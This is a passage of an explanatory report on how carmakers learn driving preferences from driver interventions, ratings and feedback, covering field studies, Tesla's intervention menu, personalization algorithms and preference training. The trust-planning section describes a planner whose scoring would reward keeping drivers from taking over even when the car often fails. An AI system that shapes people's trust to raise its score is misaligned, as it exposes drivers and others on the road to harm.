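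Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system. For situations the system was designed for, the rank correlation between interventions per minute of driving and satisfaction was −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For other interventions it was −0.32, which was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers may forgive a system for things it was never meant to do. But with 17 people, the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance.

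The drivers also disagreed. Among the adjustments at bends, turns and roundabouts, 21.2% were for going slower at turns and 21.0% were for going faster there. A carmaker that averaged these would leave the car's speed at turns unchanged and please neither group. Six drivers made over 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit, so a change that suited them would have bothered most of the others.

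The voice notes showed all of this, but they were hard to collect and process. The study began with 26 participants and lost nine, partly because of poor annotations and faulty data loggers. Someone then had to label the recordings by hand. The study also used drivers who knew the system and their routes well, because pre-tests had shown that newcomers are more cautious and take time to start correcting the car. The exact shares may therefore not hold for new owners, and a Level 2 system that also steers would give drivers other things to correct.

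### Tesla's compulsory question

Tesla tried to find out why drivers across its whole fleet took over from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system with nearly half a million subscribers. After a takeover, the screen used to show a question about the reason, which disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it. With version 14.3.2, in late April 2026, the question began to stay until the driver answered, with no button to dismiss it, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. Drivers could tap Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or record a voice note.

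Tesla has said much less publicly about the change than its customers have. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026), a third-party copy of the release notes dated 23 April, contains one line about it, asking drivers to help by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over". Tesla doesn't mention in the notes that drivers have to answer, or explain what it does with the answers. Electrek reports that Tesla added the line retroactively, and infers, plausibly, that Tesla wanted cleaner training data.

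The menu's original options were Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla soon replaced Other with Navigation because drivers had no good way to report a wrong route. Around 1 May, it shrank the menu and moved it down the screen so that it no longer blocked other controls. One tester welcomed being able to answer later, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026). By 17 May, version 14.3.3 had changed the options to Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, as Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026) reports.

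The new Parking option addressed a complaint from some owners, who take over at the end of every trip just to choose a space. But Preference and Discomfort are gone, so a driver who disliked the braking now has to choose Other or leave a voice note. None of the menus had an option for a driver who took over because they did not understand what the car was doing. Tesla could not tell from the taps alone whether such a driver needed different driving or a better explanation.

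Drivers mainly objected that the question was distracting, because it appears just after a takeover, when they may most need to look at the road. They also reported giving false answers. Several told Electrek that they tapped any option to clear the screen, and others double-tapped the microphone button, which sent an empty voice note. In *Massive UI bug and workaround*, a thread on a Cybertruck owners' forum, cybergriz complained of forgetting the reason for a takeover before answering. Two others in the thread said they often tapped Critical to get rid of the question. These anecdotes come from annoyed people and can't show how common false answers are.

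Truly critical interventions are probably rare, so false Critical labels could outnumber true ones even if drivers seldom tap Critical just to clear the screen. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 interventions are critical and drivers label all of those correctly. If they also tap Critical to clear the screen after 100 of the other 950, two-thirds of the Critical labels are false. An optional question would leave many interventions unlabeled, but the maker would know which ones, whereas it can't tell a false label from a true one.

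"Critical" is also the only option that appeared in every version of the menu, so it is the obvious one to follow over time. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that in November 2026 Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions with version 15, without giving a baseline. To judge how much the driving had improved, outsiders would need that baseline and would need to know whether drivers or engineers applied the "critical" label.

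### Silence is not approval

Version 14.3.3 also introduced a counter of the distance driven without an intervention. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, another copy of Tesla's release notes, the app also shows the driver's longest streak. The counter resets to zero when the driver takes over. Electrek considers it a game meant to discourage unnecessary interventions, and one reader worried that drivers would protect a streak until it was too late to avoid a crash. Whether or not that happens, the counter gives drivers a reason not to intervene that is unrelated to how well the car drives.

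This matters because some learning methods treat a lack of intervention as approval. Expert Intervention Learning, which Schwager and colleagues describe, assumes that the car drove acceptably wherever the human expert did not step in, and reinforces that driving. The assumption is reasonable for an expert who watches constantly and corrects every mistake, but less so for ordinary drivers. In the 2024 commuting study, 13 of 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the system where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. Not intervening therefore did indicate some satisfaction, but these were experienced users whom the researchers had told to intervene whenever they felt the need.

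A driver may also give no feedback because they are looking at a phone, or because taking over is more trouble than putting up with a slightly late lane change. A driver who dislikes the system enough to switch it off makes no interventions either.

Suppose a driver dislikes 10 of every 100 manoeuvres and overrides 5 of those 10. Some months later, the driver is paying less attention and overrides only 2. Interventions have fallen by 60%, although the car drives as before. A maker that treats the lack of an override as approval would now reinforce 8 disliked manoeuvres instead of 5. To check for this, the maker could randomly pick a few stretches of driving in which the driver did nothing, and ask about them once the car is parked.

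### Whether people agree with themselves

People can give unreliable answers even when answering is their only task. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early and very small test of this. Four people sat in a simulator while a driverless car at 90 km/h came up behind a slower one. The researchers varied the gap to the slower car, the gap to a third car behind in the next lane, and the third car's speed. In each situation, the driverless car changed lane in one trial and stayed in its lane in another, and the person pressed a "yes" or "no" key to show whether they agreed. Each person judged about 180 trials of 16 seconds.

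Liu and colleagues counted answers as inconsistent if someone gave the same answer to both actions in the same situation. By this measure, the four people were consistent in 89%, 86.7%, 78.7% and 44% of trials. Pressing the two keys at random would average 50%, so the last person's answers were no more consistent than chance. The researchers excluded that person's data and trained their models on data from the other three.

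Passengers can be inconsistent in this way without being careless. The measure assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation, but with a long gap in both lanes a sensible passenger might be happy either way and press "yes" twice. A "no difference" key would have separated indifference from confusion. The study could drop its least consistent participant, but a carmaker would still have to serve customers who answer inconsistently. The personal models' average accuracy of 86.1% covers only people whose answers passed the check.

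The study included too few people to show how consistent passengers generally are, but it does offer an easy check. Before training anything on people's answers, researchers can repeat some questions and see how often each person gives the same answer.

### Sorting interventions before learning from them

No published method covers every step from a raw log to what the driving policy should learn, but the studies support a workable order for the steps. For example, suppose an owner drives through the same long bend 40 times in a month. The speed limit is 80 km/h, the car slows to 60, and the owner intervenes on 20 of the passes.

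The maker should first discard accidental inputs. They were only 2.3% of interventions in the commuting study, but they can do disproportionate harm. In a simulator study with 43 drivers, Schwager and colleagues let the car learn from every input, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned by mistake. A very short press that the driver immediately reverses is probably accidental. Suppose one of the owner's 20 interventions fits this description. Discarding it leaves 19.

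The maker next has to separate faults and planned manoeuvres from preferences. Planned manoeuvres can make up much of a raw log. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) started with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept only 6,206 after reviewers removed turns, lane changes, stops at lights and signs, and unclear cases. Faults can be hard to recognise without video. In a separate review of safety-critical takeovers, 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the logged signals, late to appear in them or inconsistent with them. The recordings could not show which component was at fault, but a driver who braked in such a case was unlikely to be expressing a preference for gentler driving.

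On the bend, the owner braked four times for a slow tractor that the car had not detected. The maker sends those four cases to the engineers, and should do so at once, because even one occurrence of a dangerous fault deserves attention. On three other passes, the owner accelerated past 80 km/h. That is a preference, but an unlawful one, so the maker discards it. On the remaining 12 passes, the owner accelerated to about 70 km/h.

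The maker then has to correct for reaction delay, because drivers act after the event that bothered them. Logs can add to the delay by recording when the system switched off instead of when the driver first acted. Among Wang and Zhou's takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the switch-off in 65.6% of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, so using the first input helps a little, but it leaves out the time the driver took to notice and decide. If that took 1.5 seconds, a car at 60 km/h would have travelled 25 metres. A car that copied the timing of the owner's accelerator presses would brake for the bend and then accelerate in the middle of it, when the owner had wanted less braking on the way in. The speed-profile algorithm in the simulator study therefore applies the driver's correction up to three seconds earlier.

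A driver's behavior just after taking over can also be a poor model to copy. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Drivers in those seconds are mostly getting out of a difficulty, so their following distance is not a guide to what they prefer.

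The maker should require repeated interventions before the car learns a preference. Drivers in the commuting study tended to intervene consistently at particular places but not at every similar place, so one press at one bend is little evidence of what a driver wants at bends in general. Schwager and colleagues recommend accumulating interventions over several drives and adjusting the car only where they recur. The maker has to judge how many repeats are enough, and the answer depends on which passes it counts. The owner pressed 12 times in 40 passes, but on 22 of those passes was stuck behind other traffic and could not have gone faster, so the maker should count 12 presses in 18 passes.

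The maker can make that correction only if it has kept the context with the label. For each intervention, it should store the traffic, weather, place, speed limit and software version, along with the wording of any question the driver answered. If all 12 presses happened on dry roads, they provide no data about the bend in rain. By May 2026, "Other" in Tesla's menu also had to cover discomfort, so a tap on it no longer meant the same thing as in the first version. The maker should also store the date, since people's standards can change over months. With this context, it can sort the interventions again if it finds that it sorted them wrongly.

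## Adapting one car to its driver

Once a carmaker has separated a driver's preferences from faults and accidents, it can change how that driver's car behaves, but first it has to choose a driving style to aim for. People don't necessarily want a car that drives as they do, although their own style is the obvious choice because the car can record examples of it whenever they take the wheel.

### Whose style the car should have

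In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery, smoothed the recorded driving and didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own. They scored how defensive each style was using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

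On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, though most thought they were choosing their own. Across the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student said during a replay of their own driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks. The overall test also counted each student's choice on each task as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence from 15 people. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the braking, and the students could only choose among four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

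Other researchers have found that people do favour a driving style similar to their own. Ma and Zhang (2021) report in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* that drivers trusted and accepted an automated car more when its style matched theirs than when it clashed. *Investigating the effects of automated driving styles and drivers* used a questionnaire on aggressive driving to sort 32 people into aggressive and defensive drivers, then gave each person either an aggressive or a defensive car. Trust and takeovers depended on the combination of driver and car.

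These findings conflict less than they seem to. A questionnaire measures how people see their own driving, and Basu and colleagues also found that people like the style they think is theirs. An experiment with only two styles can't show whether defensive drivers would like a car that drives slightly more defensively than they do.

The average preference may not suit a particular driver. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 30 people's simulated motorway driving, then used it to imitate 24 new people. The model represented each person's style as three numbers, which the researchers could adjust to make the car more cautious or more aggressive without changing some other driving habits. More than a quarter of the 24 preferred a more cautious car than the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred a more aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast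 drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy, which suggests that not everyone wants to slow down when they become a passenger.

Preferences also vary with the situation. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, a German Aerospace Center study, 35 people compared their own driving style with four typical ones. Many liked their own, but not in every situation, and a large majority liked certain typical styles. A carmaker might therefore satisfy many customers with a good default and no personal data. In a simulator study of lane positioning, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only 47% of participants clearly perceived general differences between the styles.

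Copying manual driving is a doubtful goal for other reasons. A driver's habits include mistakes and speeding. Drivers also know when they are about to brake and passengers do not, so the same stop can feel harsher to a passenger. If a familiar style makes people trust a car more, it does so without making the car any better at handling roadworks, so a closer match could make calibration worse for someone who already overtrusts the car.

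The simplest alternative is to let people choose how the car drives. *STAGE* (2026) describes a simulated car with a slider on which zero is regular driving, negative values are more conservative and positive values are more aggressive. People don't need to know how they drive to use a slider, because they can move it until the ride feels right. But with only one setting, they can't ask the car to take a particular bend faster and also brake earlier for villages.

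### Learning from interventions, one place at a time

Schwager and colleagues designed their 2026 algorithm for preferences like these. It learns from the corrections drivers make while the system is active, so it doesn't assume they want the car to drive the way they do. It changes the car's speed only where they intervened, because drivers' corrections in the commuting study were specific to particular places.

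Take the owner from the previous section, who speeds up on a bend where the car slows to 60 km/h. Suppose the owner presses the accelerator 200 metres along the road, when the car has slowed to 64, and releases it at 260 metres. To allow for the owner's reaction delay, the algorithm stretches the recorded intervention backwards:

*d′* = *d* − 0.5(*d*_end − *d*)

Here *d* is any point in the intervention and *d*_end is where it finished. The end stays at 260 metres, while the start moves back from 200 to 170. The start can move back by no more than the car travels in three seconds, so a long press doesn't overwrite too much of the road before it. For safety, the algorithm also stretches the intervention less around sharp bends.

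The stretched record begins at 170 metres with a speed of 64 km/h, but the car was doing 72 km/h there. To remove the jump, the algorithm adds the missing 8 km/h at the start of the record, 4 km/h halfway along and nothing at the end. It then averages the result with the car's base speed at each point, because drivers tend to overcorrect. Where the owner's record shows 70 km/h and the base speed is 60 km/h, the new speed is 65 km/h. Finally, a smoothing filter removes the remaining bumps. The car uses the new profile as its base on the next drive, and if the owner intervenes again, the algorithm repeats the process.

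The averaging strongly affects how the car learns and forgets. Suppose the base speed is 80 km/h on a straight with a limit of 100, ignoring the smoothing. One driver wants 90 and accelerates to it on every drive. Another touches the accelerator by accident on the first drive, reaches 90, and brakes to 80 on every later drive to undo the change.

| After drive | Speed learned from a driver who wants 90 | Speed learned after one accidental press |
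|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 88.75 | 81.25 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Each drive halves the remaining gap. The first driver will probably stop pressing once the speed is close enough, so the car will settle slightly below what they want. The second driver needs three drives of braking to get back within 1 km/h of the original speed. Braking also switches the system off until the driver reactivates it, so correcting the mistake takes more work than making it. If the second driver does nothing, the car keeps driving at 85 km/h, because the algorithm changes a speed only when the driver corrects it.

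The algorithm averages only pedal presses. It copies a changed speed setting in full, and if the driver changes the setting shortly after a new speed limit begins, the algorithm applies the change to the whole stretch under that limit. So an accidental nudge of the speed lever can have a greater effect than an accidental press of the pedal. Schwager and colleagues recommend requiring the same correction on several drives before the algorithm learns from it, which would prevent most such errors.

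The original system always keeps to the speed limit, but after learning from earlier interventions, the adapted one could drive above 70 km/h where both the legal limit and the set speed were 70. Many drivers intervene so they can speed, so a carmaker that used this algorithm on the road would need to cap the learned speed at the legal limit after the averaging step.

### Forty-three drivers in a simulator

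To test the algorithm, Schwager and colleagues recruited 43 employees of one company, all regular users of driver assistance. The simulator sat on a moving platform, so people could feel the car accelerate and turn. Each participant repeatedly drove the same winding 4.5 km rural road, which took about three and a half minutes each time.

Every participant began with the ordinary system. They drove twice with permission to intervene and once without, then filled in questionnaires. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had already learned from their second drive and updated itself after each new drive. The researchers told them that the driving functions adjusted to their preferences in some way, but not how the two systems differed.

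| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time pressing a pedal | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a changed speed setting | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but the fall in intervention time exaggerates how much less work drivers did. The researchers counted a driver who raised the set speed once as intervening for as long as the change lasted, even if the driver did nothing else. They stopped counting the change when the adaptive system carried it over to the next drive. Drivers no longer had to enter the same change again, but they had not spent over half of the earlier drives actively correcting the car. Pedal time, which fell by nearly half, is a better measure of effort.

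Forty of the 43 participants rated the adaptive system's speeds higher, but only 34 rated the system higher overall, and six rated it lower. The most common complaint was that it didn't communicate. Several participants who preferred the adaptive system's speeds said this was their main reason for rating the ordinary system higher overall. They wanted an icon or a short text to explain why the car wasn't driving at the displayed speed. Schwager and colleagues warn that drivers may feel unsafe when a car behaves in a way they don't understand, so a change that suits a driver's taste could still reduce their trust in the carmaker.

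Because everyone drove the ordinary system first, the study can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of practice. By the fourth drive, participants knew the road and the simulator better, and may have been more willing to accept the car's speeds or tired of correcting them. The order was hard to avoid because the adaptive system needed earlier interventions to learn from. It also matches what a customer would experience. A comparison group that drove the ordinary system in both halves would have shown how much satisfaction rises with practice alone. Some of the improvement may also have come from letting the car exceed the speed limit, an effect the researchers didn't analyse separately.

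The session lasted an hour, so nobody knows whether interventions would eventually have stopped, or whether drivers would still have liked the learned speeds a month later. The test road had no situations the system wasn't designed to handle, so the algorithm never had to distinguish interventions that expressed a preference from necessary takeovers. The study also didn't measure trust calibration. A car that needs fewer corrections might speed up the loss of attention seen in the field trials, and the driver could then be slower to respond when the car needs help.

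#### Adding words to a correction

A driver can make a correction clearer by explaining it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers away from traffic cones. The car can't tell from the steering alone whether the driver wanted to avoid the cones or change lanes. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model identifies which features of the scene matter and suggests how much to change the weight on each. The more specific the words are, the more the system relies on them rather than on the steering.

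Fifteen non-expert users tried this in a driving simulator. They ranked it above a version that learned from steering alone, and the weights it learned were closer to the intended ones. But the researchers had first shown them which behaviour to teach, so the experiment tested whether people can convey a preference, not whether they can work out their own. The system also took several seconds to process each comment, which is too slow to affect the manoeuvre in progress.

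### Learning from emotions

A passenger who never touches the controls provides no interventions to learn from. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, propose using the passenger's emotions instead. Their controller plans ten seconds ahead and chooses the path with the lowest total cost. Half the weight goes to collision risk and never changes. The other half goes to the passenger's preferences:

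*J* = *w*_speed *J*_speed + *w*_sickness *J*_sickness + *w*_acceleration *J*_acceleration

Each *J* on the right is a penalty, such as one for driving slowly, and each weight *w* is how much the passenger cares about it. The three weights start at one-third each and always add up to one. Between trips, the system compares pairs of past trips and assumes that the passenger preferred the one with the higher average emotion score. It then uses Bayes' rule to favour the weights that make those preferences most likely.

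A simplified example with two costs shows how the updating works. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two types of passenger. One gives speed a weight of 0.8 and comfort a weight of 0.2, and the other does the reverse. A fast, jerky trip has a speed cost of 1 and a comfort cost of 3, while a slow, smooth trip has costs of 3 and 1. For the passenger who likes speed, the fast trip has a total cost of 1.4 and the slow one 2.6. The formula Mo and colleagues use converts this difference of 1.2 into a 77% chance of preferring the fast trip. For the passenger who likes comfort, the chance is 23%. If the real passenger seems happier on the fast trip, the probability that they like speed rises from 50% to 77%. A second such result raises it to 92%.

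Mo and colleagues tested the system on three simulated passengers, each with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, for a total of nine cases. In each case, the system learned from 256 trips of up to a minute. The researchers then compared the learned weights with the starting ones on four further trips. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases.

One of the two failures was severe. A simulated passenger called Zoey enjoyed speed until her motion sickness reached a certain level, after which her score dropped sharply. When she was simulated as highly susceptible to motion sickness, she crossed that level on one of the four test trips, and her average score fell from 0.75 to −33.25. A weighted sum lets extra speed make up for extra sickness, but no amount of speed could make up for sickness above Zoey's limit. Passengers with a firm limit need a rule that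 the car may not break, such as a cap on predicted sickness.

Collision risk has the same problem. Its weight never changes, but the planner still balances it against other factors, so it can choose a riskier path that has enough other advantages. After the car learned from the passenger who cared only about speed, at high susceptibility, its shortest time to a predicted collision on each trip averaged 1.55 seconds. The other eight averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 seconds. A separate safety check can override the planned path, and the full system had no collisions in the simulations. But its emergency manoeuvres and planning failures sometimes exceeded the car's motion limits, once reaching a sideways acceleration of 11.7 m/s² when the limit was 2.2 m/s².

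No human has yet given this system feedback. In the simulations, a formula produced the emotion score, the system could read that score perfectly, and the passengers' preferences never changed. Real readings would contain errors, as in the Tetris experiment, and those errors would change how the car drives.

### Driver profiles and spoken requests

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with what the person wants today. The researchers built on a vision-language-action model, a single model that takes in camera images and produces both text and a driving path. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove through 20 situations in a simulator. The researchers trained one network to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the person's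 driving. Training made the two lists more similar when they came from the same person and less similar when they came from different people.

The driving model then uses the questionnaire's numbers to adjust its planned speed and steering. This lets the car adapt to a new owner before they have driven it. It also means two people who give the same answers get the same driving, even if they drive differently.

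The driver can express short-term wishes by saying something like "I'm in a rush". During training, a large language model proposed how to weight safety, efficiency and comfort for each kind of instruction, and experts reviewed the proposals. Unlike Mo and colleagues' system, this one allows requests to change the safety settings, so an aggressive instruction lets the car accept a shorter time to collision.

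The instructions changed how the car drove in a benchmark of simulated routes. Trips averaged 27 seconds with aggressive instructions and 47 seconds with conservative ones, with success rates of 67.4% and 71.6%. Both rates were slightly higher than the original model's 66%, so the extra training did not make the car less capable overall. But in emergency-braking situations, an aggressive instruction lowered the overall driving score for one driver's profile from 95 to 84. A request to hurry is least appropriate in those situations, and a fixed safety limit would have to take priority over it.

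To test the profiles, ten evaluators compared recordings of four drivers with the model's imitations and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers from the training data, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two new ones. An earlier method scored between 3.5 and 6.2. The imitations were recognisable, but the evaluators did not rate whether anyone would want to ride in the car. Given Basu and colleagues' results, a driver might recognise their own style in such a car and still prefer a gentler style.

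### Planning around the person's trust

A car could also adapt to how much its driver trusts it. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues tried this in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, an extended version of a paper they presented in 2021. In an online study, they first showed 100 people videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. After each video, participants said whether they would take over, watched what happened next and rated their trust. The researchers used the answers to model how trust rises and falls, and how likely a person with a given level of trust is to take over.

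The car cannot observe the driver's trust directly, so the planner keeps an estimate of it and chooses a route using the predicted takeovers. The planner's reward is 3 points when the car handles a pedestrian by itself, 2 for an obstacle, 1 for a truck, 5 for an empty road, and zero when the human drives. When the model included trust, the planner chose a route where the driver met the truck first and the pedestrian last, whereas the route chosen without trust began with the pedestrian.

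Twenty-two people then tried the routes in a moving simulator, 11 on each. Those on the trust-based route, who met the truck first, generally reported more trust, took over less and earned the planner more points. But both routes contained the same four kinds of road segment, so anyone who never took over would have earned the planner 11 points on either route. The higher scores only show that this group let the car drive more.

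This would be an improvement if people had been taking over needlessly, which they had in this experiment because the simulated car never failed. On a real road, the same scoring could encourage overtrust. The planner would lose 9 points if the car failed to handle a pedestrian, so if the car succeeds with probability *p*, leaving it in control is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average. This exceeds the zero points for manual driving when *p* is above 0.75. The planner would therefore score higher on average when the driver leaves the car in control around pedestrians, even if the car failed one time in five.

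To calibrate trust, the planner would need realistic success rates for each kind of situation, a much larger penalty for dangerous failures, and points for driver takeovers where the car is likely to fail. It would then sometimes score higher by lowering the driver's trust, for example with a warning before a junction the car handles badly.

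## Training a shared driving policy on human judgements

Adjusting one car to take a bend at its owner's preferred 65 km/h affects only that car, but retraining a shared driving policy changes every car in the fleet, including those whose owners never gave feedback. The carmaker has to combine judgements from many people who disagree, and any mistakes in the update reach everyone at once unless it is released in stages.

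The policy can usually drive before this training begins. It has learned by imitation, meaning engineers adjusted it until its planned paths came close to those of human drivers in recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement that follows "post-training" and explains why imitation isn't enough. A car that drifts slightly off the lane centre gets into positions that rarely occur in the recordings, and its errors grow there. Two paths can also be equally close to the human driver's path even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard. A person who compares the two can judge which is better, which the recording doesn't show.

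### From choices to scores

A rater who compares two paths makes a choice, but training needs numbers. Most methods convert one into the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each path a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers path *a* to path *b* depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r_a* − *r_b*)))

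If two paths have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change these chances, so comparisons alone can't show that either path is good. Training finds the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

Random labelling errors make the estimated gap between *a* and *b* too small. Suppose the true gap is 1, so that 73 of 100 raters would choose *a*, but accidents and carelessness flip 20% of the labels at random. About 58 of the 73 choices for *a* stay the same, and about 5 of the 27 choices for *b* become choices for *a*. The share of labels favouring *a* falls to about 64%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.57.

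| True gap | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with 20% flipped | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

With random labelling errors, the better path still scores higher, but the largest gaps shrink most. If 20% of labels are flipped, agreement can't exceed 80%, so the learned gap can't exceed 1.39 however bad the worse path is. Random errors therefore most distort comparisons on which nearly everyone would agree, such as a safe path against a dangerous one. A maker that knows the error rate can correct for it, and repeating some questions helps to estimate it. Real errors may not be random, though. Drivers who tap "Critical" to clear the screen all err in the same direction, which biases the scores as well as shrinking them.

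The maker also has to decide what the score of a path measures. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe two common choices. The score can add up how good each moment of the path is, or it can measure how far each action fell short of the best one available. If another driver cuts in and the car has to brake hard, the path does badly on the first measure because the braking is unpleasant, but it does well on the second if nothing better was possible. Raters may use either measure if the maker doesn't tell them which one it means.

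### Training a reward model first

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a scene and a path and outputs the score *r*. To train one, the maker collects preference pairs and has the model score both paths in each pair. If a rater preferred *a* but the model scored it 0.3 below *b*, the formula gives that choice a probability of 43%. Training then raises the score of *a* and lowers that of *b*, making larger corrections for less probable choices.

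The maker next uses the reward model to train the driving policy. The policy generates several paths for each of many scenes, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring paths more likely. Most versions also penalise the policy for moving too far from its imitation-trained starting point, so that training for higher scores doesn't erode its basic competence.

This route is useful because the reward model can score millions of paths that nobody has looked at. But those scores are extrapolations, and the policy may learn to exploit their errors. Yang and colleagues cite DriveCritic as a reward model trained on people's pairwise preferences. Many rewards in driving research come from fixed rules instead, and some are given for consistency between a model's stated reasoning and its path.

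### Optimising directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation, which researchers developed for language models, does without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's own probabilities as the score:

*r* = *β* log(*π*_new / *π*_old)

Here *π*_old is the probability the original policy gives to a path, *π*_new is the probability after training, and *β* is a number the maker chooses. A path scores highly if training has made it more likely. The maker keeps a frozen copy of the original policy, puts the two scores for each preference pair into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the new policy until the formula fits the labels.

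Suppose the original policy gives a gentle stop and a late, hard stop a probability of 10% each. Training raises the gentle stop to 20% and lowers the hard one to 5%. With *β* = 1, the score gap is log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39, which predicts that 80% of people prefer the gentle stop. If 80% of the labels favour the gentle stop, the prediction matches them and training doesn't widen the gap further. With *β* = 0.5, training would have to fit the same labels by making the gentle stop 16 times as likely as the hard one, instead of four times. The same labels therefore change the driving more when *β* is smaller.

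Many datasets have only one label per pair, so they give the policy no measured preference rate, such as 80%, to match, and training can keep pushing the two probabilities apart. To prevent this, the maker has to stop training early or add a penalty. This method is simpler than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, but the policy learns only from the pairs in the dataset. Yang and colleagues warn that the gain may be small if those pairs don't involve real trade-offs. For example, thousands of comparisons between two comfortable, safe paths would teach the policy nothing about when to brake hard.

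### Learning from interventions

An intervention also shows that the driver preferred their own action to the car's, but only for the moments when the driver was in control. The log has no labels for the more dangerous moments that would have followed if the driver had not intervened. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap.

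Once a second, their system predicts where the car would go if it kept the same steering and acceleration for the next second, and shows this path on the screen as a line of dots. If the dots run into another vehicle, the overseer takes over. The system records the overseer's action and the one the car would have taken. It then copies this pair of actions to the next four predicted positions, covering 0.4 seconds, assuming the overseer would have made the same correction at each. The policy learns to imitate the overseer's recorded actions and to prefer them to its own at the predicted positions.

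Copying the correction further ahead covers more of the danger, but steering that was right at the start is less likely to be right later. Cai and colleagues prove a limit, accounting for both effects, on how far the policy can fall short of the overseer. In their driving tests, copying the correction four steps ahead worked best.

In the main driving test, five university students with driving licences and video-game experience corrected a simulated car with a gamepad. After 10,000 training steps, or about 12 minutes, the policy reached its destination without help in 76% of attempts on new routes. The next best method reached it in 46%. The students had been in control for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for that method. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats a lack of intervention as approval, succeeded in 1% of attempts.

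In separate runs with a neural network as the overseer, the policy succeeded in 80% of attempts after 6,000 steps, while the best rival reached 56% after 10,000. In tests with the same simulated overseer, removing the copied comparisons cut success from 81% to 42%, so most of the method's advantage seems to come from them.

A car that fails to arrive on a quarter of its trips is far from ready for the road, and all the tests were in simulation. Cai and colleagues also assume that the overseer always knows and makes the right correction. The students were told to intervene only if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. With a fleet, the manufacturer would first have to remove accidental interventions and those for parking or speeding, because this method would copy one accidental press to four more positions.

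### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

A maker that trains a driving policy on human judgements also needs to test the policy. A common test measures how far a planned path lies from the one a human driver took, but in an emergency several paths may be acceptable. *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset paper (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), proposes scoring plans against paths that people have rated.

The dataset contains 4,021 segments of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control nearby. To show how rare they are, Xu and colleagues applied their selection process to 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total.

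For each rated segment, a labeller finds the earliest moment the critical event is visible. An existing model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

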